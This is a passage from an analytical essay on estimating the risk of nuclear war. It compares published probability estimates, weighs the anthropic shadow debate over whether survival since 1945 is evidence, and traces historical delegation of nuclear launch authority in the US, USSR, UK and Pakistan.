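| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 0.01–0.9% (its inputs) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% | – |
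| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05% | – |
| 80,000 Hours | Nuclear war in the next 100 years | – | 0.2–0.7% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A launch on a false alarm is only one way a nuclear war could start, so its probability should be lower than that of nuclear war from all causes. Yet Barrett and colleagues' median for such a launch is more than twice Rodriguez's figure for any US–Russian nuclear war. The estimates near 1 per cent are also less independent than they seem, because they share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their most likely value for the rate of crises from Hellman and their rate of nuclear terrorism from the 2005 survey. Rodriguez used both their result and that survey.

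### What such estimates are good for

Congress ordered the study to which Hellman had sent his comments. He had urged the committee to begin by asking how great the risk was, but the resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no estimate because the committee did no risk analysis of its own. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war empirically, and that expert judgement is often all that is available for parts of the problem. It was also unclear to the committee whether the overall risk is rising or falling.

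The committee listed seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war, including preventive attack, escalation and unauthorised launch, and warned that analysts who leave some out will underestimate the risk. The warning applies to both detailed models. Barrett and colleagues left out all deliberate attacks, and Lundgren left out surprise attacks in peacetime, leaders who start a war out of madness or malice, and terrorists.

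The National Academies also concluded that comparisons between options may be more useful to decision makers than absolute risks. In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believes that the other has done so. Even if the 0.9 per cent figure is badly wrong, moving the submarines might still be worthwhile, provided that short warning times are a large part of the danger.

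Officials make such comparisons whether or not they use numbers. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a report on a pilot study of whether forecasting can help reduce the danger, cites an example from a history of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's more hawkish advisers favoured whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured whatever was least likely to lead to nuclear war. Choosing between these policies requires a rough idea of how much each changes the risk. The cumulative-hazard argument depends on the absolute level of risk, which is much harder to know.

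### The forecasts of autumn 2022

In October 2022, as Russia was losing ground in Ukraine and its leaders were hinting at nuclear use, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at one in six. Forecasting groups gave much lower figures. No such war followed, but that doesn't show that Tegmark was wrong and the groups were right, because his estimate also implied that war would probably not happen.

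The evidence for that is very slight. The chance of no war was 83 per cent if Tegmark's figure was correct and 99 per cent if the correct figure was 1 per cent. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely should afterwards give Tegmark's a probability of 46 per cent and the other 54 per cent. Even a forecast that war was impossible would be favoured over Tegmark's by a factor of only 1.2. A war would have been much stronger evidence, favouring his figure over the 1 per cent by about seventeen to one.

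Hellman's wartime estimate of 1 per cent a month is just as hard to refute, because even at that rate there is a 70 per cent chance that three years pass safely. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people by 2024 or by 2030. No such event had happened by 2024, but this too is only weak evidence for a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 5 per cent.

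*Ukraine Post 8*, a blog post on the risk of nuclear war, calls scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless here" and says that claiming "I was right" afterwards means nothing. That is nearly true of a single forecast, but a long series is more informative. If someone gave ten separate warnings, each putting the risk at one in six, and none came true, the odds would shift by a factor of about six in favor of a rival who had put the risk near zero each time.

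## Whether survivors can learn from their own survival

All the estimates based on the years since 1945 treat those years like a run of coin flips, where a long absence of heads suggests that heads is unlikely. But if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so anyone who looks back will find a history without such a war, whether the risk was high or low. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that humanity's survival is little or no evidence that the past was safe.

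The anthropic shadow is the claim that survivors underestimate past risk because their history cannot include a catastrophe that would have killed them. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If the claim is correct, the earlier calculations fail for the largest wars. Those calculations used Bayes's theorem to lower the probability of a 10 per cent yearly hazard from 25 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but if survivors can learn nothing from their survival, the probability should stay at 25 per cent.

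### The case for discounting survival

Max Tegmark, the physicist who put the risk of nuclear war at one in six in 2022, had stated a strong form of the objection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They considered cosmic disasters that could destroy the Earth or the whole region of space around it, and argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security. Even if such disasters typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, all observers would still live in places that had been lucky so far.

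They then looked for evidence unaffected by this kind of luck. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions would survive long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on older planets. From this they calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. They warned that this limit does not generally apply to disasters caused by humans, such as nuclear annihilation.

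Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, measured the size of the supposed error. In their model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. If humans are still alive afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. There is then a 50 per cent chance that no eruption happens, and a 5 per cent chance that one happens and humans survive. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past in only 5 cases out of 55, or one in eleven, while the true chance is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as the chance of surviving an eruption falls, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no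 confidence in historically based probability estimates".

"Anthropic Shadow" lists nuclear war among the risks to humanity's existence but concentrates on natural ones. Its examples of hazards that survivors would underestimate, because the worst cases leave no one to observe them, are asteroid and comet impacts, giant volcanic eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares.

A nuclear version of the objection is modelled on an argument from cosmology. The constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life, and some physicists explain this by supposing that there are many universes, of which only the habitable ones contain observers. There might likewise be many versions of the Earth, most of them ruined by nuclear war. Suppose half of them have had a war that left 5 per cent of the population. About 95 per cent of the people now alive would then live on an Earth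 that had stayed at peace. People on peaceful Earths would remain the majority until war had struck more than about 95 per cent of the Earths. On this view, even a very unlikely run of lucky escapes from near misses needs no special explanation, because most people live on Earths that escaped.

This argument assumes that the other Earths exist. If they do, many people could observe a long peace even if the Cold War was very dangerous. But many more would observe one if the Cold War was safe, so the argument has not yet shown that the peace is useless as evidence.

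### Why the two effects cancel

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that survivors should expect to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel. This leaves the ordinary estimate, that the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

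His model is close to that of Ćirković and colleagues. Before each generation there is some chance of a giant eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, counts the past eruptions and wants to know how often they happen.

Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations, a rate of one in eleven, and knows that life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each one. He compares two possible true rates, one in eleven and one in two. Life has about a 15 per cent chance of lasting 22 generations at the lower rate, and about a two in a million chance at the higher rate. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to one. Among histories in which life survives, however, exactly two eruptions are about fifteen times more likely at the higher rate, because when eruptions are frequent, life usually survives only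 if unusually few occur. Dividing 79,000 by fifteen gives odds of roughly 5,000 to one for the lower rate.

Jack would get the same odds if he ignored the danger to life and counted eruptions like heads in 22 coin flips. Given two eruptions, the chance that neither was fatal is 1 per cent whatever the eruption rate, so his survival gives him no evidence about the rate beyond the count.

The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct for predicting what Jack will find when the true rate is known. If he knew that the true rate was one in two, he should expect to find eruptions before only one generation in eleven. But finding one in eleven does not mean he should multiply by 5.5 to estimate the true rate. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, because Ćirković and colleagues leave out what survival had already shown about the rate. He finds the same mistake in Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation.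 When he uses all the evidence in their model, including the fact that this region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, their minimum of 2.5 billion years between disasters rises to 4.5 billion, the same as it would be with no selection effect.

### Nets, centenarians and Martians

The anthropic shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. If Sarah fishes a pond with a net that lets through any fish shorter than six inches, she learns little from her catch about the smaller fish. People might think that history is similar, because we can observe only events that leave survivors.

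Thomas changes one detail of the example: someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah knows this. The large holes are now strong evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that fact alone cannot settle what her evidence shows. She also has to consider what she can infer about the pond from the size of the holes. Similarly, Jack can infer from life having lasted until his generation that fatal eruptions are probably rare.

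His other comparison involves survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of the whole group they came from. David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random from those who eat the diet, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

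To find out which group Jack resembles, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She knows the same facts about Earth as Jack, but a fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented her from existing, so she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. Jack's evidence differs from hers only in that he knows he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely at one eruption rate than another, so Jack and Jill should reach the same estimate. By the same reasoning, a Martian historian who had watched Earth since 1945 would lower her estimate of nuclear risk, and people on Earth should too.

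Thomas also checks whether it matters that eruptions affect how many people ever live. He replaces the eruptions with coin flips, and extinction with a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. The dog's silence adds no information once the number of heads is known, and he argues that the calculation for Jill is the same. *Antropocentric Bias* makes a related point by removing the observers from a standard puzzle about sampling. A coloured ball of unknown origin is still more likely to have come from the larger of two groups, even though nobody's existence depends on it.

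One reader disputes the comparison with Mars in the comments on *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a blog post about nuclear war. The reader argues that if the inhabitants of most planets blow themselves up, outsiders should be surprised to see the Earth survive, but people on Earth should not, because every surviving population lives on a planet that survived. Whether this matters depends on how people should think of themselves among all the observers who might have existed.

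### Two rules for counting observers

Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if someone had first picked a world according to its ordinary probability and then picked them at random from the observers in it. The observers who could have been picked form the reference class, which might include all humans or only those alive today. Under the self-indication assumption, people also weight each world's probability by its number of observers, so a possible world with twice as many people starts with twice the weight.

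The rules give different answers to some questions. If a world is equally likely to contain ten people or a hundred, a person who learns that she is number seven had a one-in-ten chance of that position in the small world and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the large one. Under self-sampling, she should therefore favour the small world by ten to one. Under self-indication, she started by favouring the large world by ten to one, so learning her position brings her back to even odds. Self-sampling in this form leads to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity's future is probably short because otherwise people alive now would be unusually early.

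The simplest reply to the anthropic shadow needs neither rule. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. His answer is yes, though he says he had realised this only a few months before, and five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference got it wrong. He attributes the mistake to confusing two probabilities. The probability that people discussing the Cold War have survived it is 1, however dangerous it was. The relevant probability is that the Cold War was safe, given that they survived, and their survival raises it because they were more likely to survive a safe Cold War than a dangerous one.

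A critic could reply that the relevant person is someone living after the Cold War, who was certain to observe survival whether the risk had been high or low. One of Armstrong's commenters answers that the critic is asking what someone who already knows the outcome would learn from hearing it again. Armstrong later marked the rest of his post, which proposed a general method for such problems, as obsolete, but he did not retract this argument.

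### A Cold War that was either safe or dangerous

Suppose the Cold War was either safe, with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, or dangerous, with a 90 per cent chance, and that both were equally likely beforehand. Ordinary updating on the peace that followed gives the probability that it was dangerous:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 per cent

An anthropic shadow, which makes peace weaker evidence that the Cold War was safe, appears if there are many Earths, either all safe or all dangerous, and the reference class for self-sampling includes only people living after the Cold War. Suppose a war leaves half as many people as peace would. If the Earths are dangerous and ten in 100 stay at peace, those ten have ten units of population and the 90 that go to war have 45, so 10/55 of people, or 18 per cent, live on an Earth that stayed at peace. If the Earths are safe and 90 in 100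 stay at peace, the share is 90/95, or 95 per cent. Starting from even odds, someone who learns that their Earth stayed at peace should assign a 16 per cent chance that the Cold War was dangerous. That chance is higher if a war leaves fewer people.

| Population after a war, compared with peace | Chance that the Cold War was dangerous |
|---|---|
| The same | 10% |
| Nine tenths | 11% |
| Half | 16% |
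| One tenth | 35% |
| One twentieth | 41% |
| Nobody | 50% |

In the last row, people learn nothing from past peace, which is the result described in the objection. Under the self-indication assumption, which weights each kind of Earth by its population, the probability of danger returns to 10 per cent in every row. When war leaves half as many people, the safe Earths have 95 units of population and the dangerous ones 55, so the starting odds are 95 to 55 in favour of safety. The share of people who look back on peace is 90 in 95 on the safe Earths and 10 in 55 on the dangerous ones. Multiplying the populations by these shares gives odds of 90 to 10.

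Self-sampling also gives 10 per cent if there is only one Earth and the reference class includes everyone who ever lives on it. A history that ends in peace has the same population whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous, so a person picked from that history is equally likely to live after the Cold War in both cases. The result therefore depends only on the chances of peace.

If there are many Earths, including earlier generations in the reference class removes most of the shadow. If ten times as many people lived before the Cold War as after it, the figure in the last row falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. The shadow disappears completely if some Earths are safe and others dangerous. Suppose there are 100 of each, and 90 of the safe ones and ten of the dangerous ones stay at peace. Nine in ten of the people who look back on peace then live on a safe Earth.

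In the same mixed group, a government that ignored its own survival would overestimate its future risk. If the peaceful Earths went through a second Cold War as dangerous as the first, nine of the safe ones and nine of the dangerous ones would have a nuclear war, or 18 in 100. A government that still gave even odds to being on a safe or a dangerous Earth would expect 50 in 100.

Researchers worked through similar cases in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. One commenter, Trammell, supposed that the yearly risk of a fatal eruption was equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. After one safe year in a world that could last at most two years, self-sampling and self-indication both put the chance of the higher risk at 36 per cent. If the world could last three years, self-sampling gave 40 per cent and self-indication still gave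 36. Both figures are well below the original 50 per cent, and Trammell attributed the difference between them to the Doomsday Argument.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that self-sampling could produce a real shadow if people compared themselves only with observers at the same stage of history. He called this a "wild" choice of reference class and had not found Ćirković and colleagues arguing for it. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it. Without an argument for this restriction, the 50 per cent figure has little support.

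Thomas's reply also depends on accepting the rule that people in normal situations should match their expectations to known chances. He thinks puzzles about a person who has no idea who or where he is are no reason to give it up. He expects this to be controversial, but anyone who rejects the rule for Jack would have to explain why it holds for an ordinary coin whose result affects how many people will live.

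### How much of this applies to nuclear war

The argument over sampling rules matters most for events that leave no one alive, and most scenarios of nuclear war leave many survivors. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post on mutually assured destruction, compares the objection to a coin controlled by a demon that kills everyone when the coin lands tails, so survivors will have seen only heads. But a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed billions and still left many people alive. The post argues that the bias depends on the ratio between today's population and what it would have been after a war, including any recovery since. The closer the two numbers are, the stronger the evidence from the peace that deterrence worked.

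The table shows that the effect shrinks quickly as the death toll falls. Even with the restricted reference class, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would raise the figure only from 10 to 11 per cent, and a single bomb on a city would barely change it. If wars were likely but left half the population alive, most people would be living after one, as 45 people in 55 are on the dangerous Earths in the example.

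No one has dropped a nuclear bomb on a city since Nagasaki, although almost everyone would have survived to record a single attack. Ćirković and colleagues suggest a similar check for asteroids, estimating the rate of large impacts from smaller ones, whose craters people can find. Inferring the risk of a large nuclear war from the record of smaller attacks is much less certain.

Ordinary survivorship bias is easier to correct than the anthropic shadow, which concerns histories that nobody can add to the data. Survivorship bias arises when an analyst chooses cases by their outcome, as David did with his centenarians. Someone who leaves out 1945 only because it contains two bombings makes the same mistake, and can correct it by putting the year back.

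Some people use the selection effect to explain why there was no nuclear war, rather than to estimate the risk of one. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* describes a Facebook discussion in which the most popular explanation was that people are more likely to live in a world without a nuclear war. The post compares this with asking why King George VI had five siblings. Anyone who knows that he had five must live in a world where he did, so the same reasoning would "explain" any known fact.

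One commenter replied that nuclear war changes the number of observers, while another royal sibling does not. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the explanation work. The post compares it to telling someone drenched by a sprinkler that dry people never ask why they are wet, which is true but does not identify who turned on the water. Similarly, a selection effect cannot show whether deterrence, careful officers or luck prevented nuclear war. The idea still has supporters. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied it to world politics, and a commenter objected that this was belief in "literal magic" under another name.

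Even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow can learn something from the years since 1945. Suppose that one nuclear use in four would grow into a war that killed everyone, which is very pessimistic, and that survival is no evidence about how likely such wars are. The other three in four would have left survivors to record them, and none has happened in 81 years. Allowing for the wars no one would survive raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk of any nuclear use from 3.6 to about 4.8 per cent, still far below the 37 per cent that Snow's ten-year forecast required.

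## How many states and people could start a nuclear war

The estimates drawn from the years since 1945 treat the world as a single source of risk, while the cumulative-hazard argument more often starts from the number of actors. For nuclear weapons, that number depends on whether one counts the governments that own them or the people who can fire them.

### The nuclear states that never appeared

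In the early 1960s, American leaders feared that far more states would soon have nuclear weapons than the nine that have them today. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers of the time might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. As a candidate in 1960, he had warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the presidential term in 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

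Five weeks before the 1963 news conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a memorandum on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban. It named eight countries that could probably build a bomb within about ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. If all eight had done so, there would have been twelve nuclear powers, well below the upper end of Kennedy's range.

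Only China, India and Israel went on to build the bomb. By 1975 there were at most seven nuclear states, counting Israel and India, which had tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea built theirs later. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and announced this in 1993. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

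McNamara listed the countries that could build a bomb, and most of them decided against it. West Germany and Japan relied on American promises to defend them. Sweden dropped its programme in the 1960s, South Korea and Taiwan dropped theirs under American pressure, and Argentina, Brazil and Libya later gave theirs up too. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States signed in 1968, promise not to acquire a bomb and accept inspections, except for the five states that had tested one before 1967. Before that treaty, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was generally a secondary issue, according to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, although both superpowers became stricter about it after France's first test in 1960.

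Kennedy had said "unless we are successful", so the outcome doesn't refute him. His successor's advisers were more hopeful. They concluded in the *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* (Office of the Historian) that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely while the superpowers' arms race continued. Most countries did abstain, although the race continued for another two decades.

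Governments can therefore change the number of actors. If each nuclear state independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war each year, 25 of them would have a 71 per cent chance of causing at least one within fifty years, and nine would have a 36 per cent chance.

### Why governments let officers decide

Counting governments understates the number of people who could start a nuclear war. In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. In most if not all nuclear states, the people with legal authority rank far above those who can physically launch the weapons.

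Governments face what the American political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. They want weapons that will always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack on the capital, but that nobody will ever fire by accident or without permission. Steps towards one aim often set back the other. A lock that only the president can open will stop a rogue colonel, but it will also prevent retaliation if the president is dead.

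Predelegation is permission given in advance to a subordinate to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a new order. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that it costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack, and that it is quicker than the legal line of succession. That line runs through officials who may be dead, out of reach or ignorant of the war plans. But a commander who may have to act alone needs everything that goes into a valid launch order, so he could give an unauthorised order that looked valid to everyone below him.

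Vipin Narang, another political scientist, argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019) that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whatever its rules about authority. The important difference between states is when they do so. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that some states may loosen control as a crisis unfolds because they cannot risk their weapons failing when they need them most. If so, the number of people able to start a nuclear war is highest when the danger is already greatest.

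### What American commanders could do

President Truman opposed delegating the decision to use atomic bombs to anyone. In July 1948 he told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who possessed one could detonate it, and Truman kept them in a civilian commission's custody.

By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and the United States had almost no early warning and no reliable way to send a president's orders to its forces. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), Eisenhower allowed air defence forces in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In May 1957 he authorised broader instructions, and he approved them in 1959 after repeatedly revising the drafts.

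According to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions for the National Security Archive, commanders could respond to a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, an attack on a major American force, or a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied. They could act only if there was no time or no means to get the president's decision, and their authority lapsed once they could reach him or his successor.

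The American commander in Europe could also have used nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, if Soviet and allied troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* summarises a 1957 draft that limited him to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, had separate orders. The surviving text in Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers an authenticated nuclear attack on the United States in which the commander had no contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but censors have removed what he could then do. The parallel orders to the Atlantic commander, in Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*,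 told him to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven to read the instructions. Some of these commanders interpreted their authority broadly. Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. Nothing in the declassified conditions allowed a commander to strike first.

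In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this, and Johnson renewed them in 1964.

By then the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was killed or disappeared in an attack. They required this even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and he approved instructions that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and a conventional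 reply to a conventional attack. The new instructions also arranged for others to take over the "personal authority" of four top commanders if they were unavailable. More than seven people might therefore have held the authority, but the public documents do not give the number.

It's harder to say when predelegation ended. Feaver and Geers cite reports of a 1976 plan to revoke at least some of it. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992. It belonged to the head of North American air defence, who could use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. But unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, and in 2012 Burr wrote that the matter was still not on the public record. The 1992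 date is the best available, but the evidence is incomplete.

### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, described a much wider delegation. He studied nuclear command in the Pacific from 1959 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. In *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, he says that, with Eisenhower's permission, regional commanders had passed their authority on to subordinates in case communications failed, and that contact between Washington and the Pacific failed every day.

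At a 1977 news conference, reported in Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg said that in 1960 a major at Kunsan in South Korea had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, he recalls seeing fighters at Kadena on Okinawa that carried bombs of the same size and could take off at ten minutes' notice. Each fighter had a single pilot and no other crew who could have stopped him.

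The evidence for the lower levels of this chain is mostly Ellsberg's own testimony. His nuclear papers were lost after a tropical storm wrecked the dump where his brother had hidden them, so his book relies on memory, notes and documents released since, as the magazine Undark recounts. The released documents confirm that the Pacific commander had advance authority and that by 1968 it could pass to someone else. No released order gives such authority to a major, and Eisenhower's recorded views are evidence against such an order. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted the few officers who read the instructions to certify that they had shown them to nobody else.

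Ellsberg may still be right, since commanders sometimes do things that presidents have not approved, and much of the record is secret. His example matters even if the major had no authority, because any count of people who could start a nuclear war should include an officer who has usable bombs and believes he is authorized to use them.

### Locks, submarines and orders from the dead

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, and the armed forces gradually fitted them to other weapons. The locks reduce the number of people who can use a weapon, but not the number who handle it. They cannot restrain a commander who has been authorized in advance to use nuclear weapons, because he must have the codes to exercise that authority.

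American missile submarines had no comparable external controls for decades. According to Knight-Boyle, their crews could technically launch without contacting higher command until 1997, when the navy finished fitting a coded control device. The navy had 41 of these submarines by the late 1960s, with two crews each, so about eighty captains commanded a crew that could have launched nuclear missiles by itself. No captain could launch alone, because several officers had to take part.

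Lewis and Tertrais name the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries with coded locks or similar controls. Britain instead relies on trust in its submarine officers. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, who keep them in a safe and open them only if an attack has destroyed the British government. Former officials have said the letters may tell a commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use their own judgement. The last option delegates the decision completely. Nobody outside the government knows how many prime ministers have chosen it, because officials destroy the letters unread when a prime minister leaves office.

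Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. In the mid-1980s they put into service a system called Perimeter, which many Western writers call "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers who described it after the Cold War, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the link to the General Staff was lost, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it. Perimeter gave leaders a reason to wait if an alarm was doubtful, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival. It also left the final decision to those few officers, who would have no one to consult.

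### Soviet weapons in and around Cuba

During the missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for battlefield and coastal defence, besides those for the missiles that could reach American cities. American invasion planners did not know about these smaller warheads. According to several Russian accounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told General Issa Pliyev, his commander on the island, that he could use some of them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence ministry drafted a written order saying this in September, but the minister did not sign it. In late October Moscow told Pliyev not to use any nuclear weapon without its permission. Historians disagree over whether Khrushchev's earlier conversation with Pliyev ever really gave him authority to use the weapons on his own.

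Four Soviet submarines on their way to Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also on board, helped calm Savitsky down.

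Arkhipov's own account placed the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have taken this for an attack. Some other veterans doubt that Savitsky gave the order Orlov remembered. Veterans also disagree about the captains' instructions. Some recall permission to fire if an attack damaged the submarine, while others say that only Moscow could give the order. The witnesses' accounts do not firmly establish the popular claim that three officers had to agree and that Arkhipov alone refused. But in both Orlov's and Arkhipov's accounts, the officers on B-59 were out of contact with Moscow and had a nuclear weapon that they were physically able to fire.

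### Pakistan's short-range missiles

The same problem arises with Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 to 70 kilometres that Pakistan first tested in 2011. It is meant to deter or stop an advance by Indian armoured forces. Critics argue that because its range is so short, Pakistan would have to place it near the front, where Indian troops could overrun it or cut its communications, and that this would pressure Pakistan's leaders to let local commanders fire it. Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders, keeps control of every nuclear weapon at all times.

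Arceneaux (2023) supports the critics' general concern, arguing in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Ellsberg considers it virtually certain that Pakistan and every other nuclear state have secretly delegated authority, but in his summary he infers this from American and Soviet practice and offers no direct evidence about Pakistan. Narang's argument about timing suggests that the critics and the officials could both be partly right, because a battery commander may have no usable weapon in peacetime but gain one when the warheads leave storage and the codes go out.

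### What the larger number implies

Nobody knows how many people could have started a nuclear war at any one time, but hundreds is a reasonable guess for the Cold War, given that there were eighty submarine captains alone. If it was 300 people at a time for forty years, that makes 12,000 person-years without a launch. The method used earlier for the world as a whole then gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of about one in 4,000 per person per year. Most of these people must have been very reliable or had very little opportunity or reason to fire.

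The larger number doesn't raise the estimate of the total risk. Three hundred people at that upper limit together produce a risk of about 7 per cent a year, the same limit that forty years without use would set for a single actor. Someone who learned that 600 people could have launched, rather than 300, should halve the limit for each person and leave the total unchanged. The estimate of the total should rise only if there is separate evidence about individuals, such as how often officers in charge of nuclear weapons become mentally ill or disobey orders.

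This calculation also unrealistically treats every person-year as an independent trial. The officers had similar training and followed similar orders, most of which forbade firing unless an attack was under way. A peaceful year at sea shows very little about what a captain would do if he lost contact with his government during an attack.

Suppose that a crisis bad enough to tempt officers into launching happens on average once in fifty years, that each of 300 people then has a 1 per cent chance of launching, and that nobody launches at other times. The average risk per person is 0.02 per cent a year. If these risks were independent, the total risk would be 5.8 per cent a year and the chance of forty safe years would be 9 per cent. Because all the danger falls in a few crises, the total risk actually averages 1.9 per cent a year and the chance of forty safe years is about 46 per cent. But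 if such a crisis came, the chance that at least one person would launch is 95 per cent, so a long safe record would mostly mean that the crisis had not yet happened.

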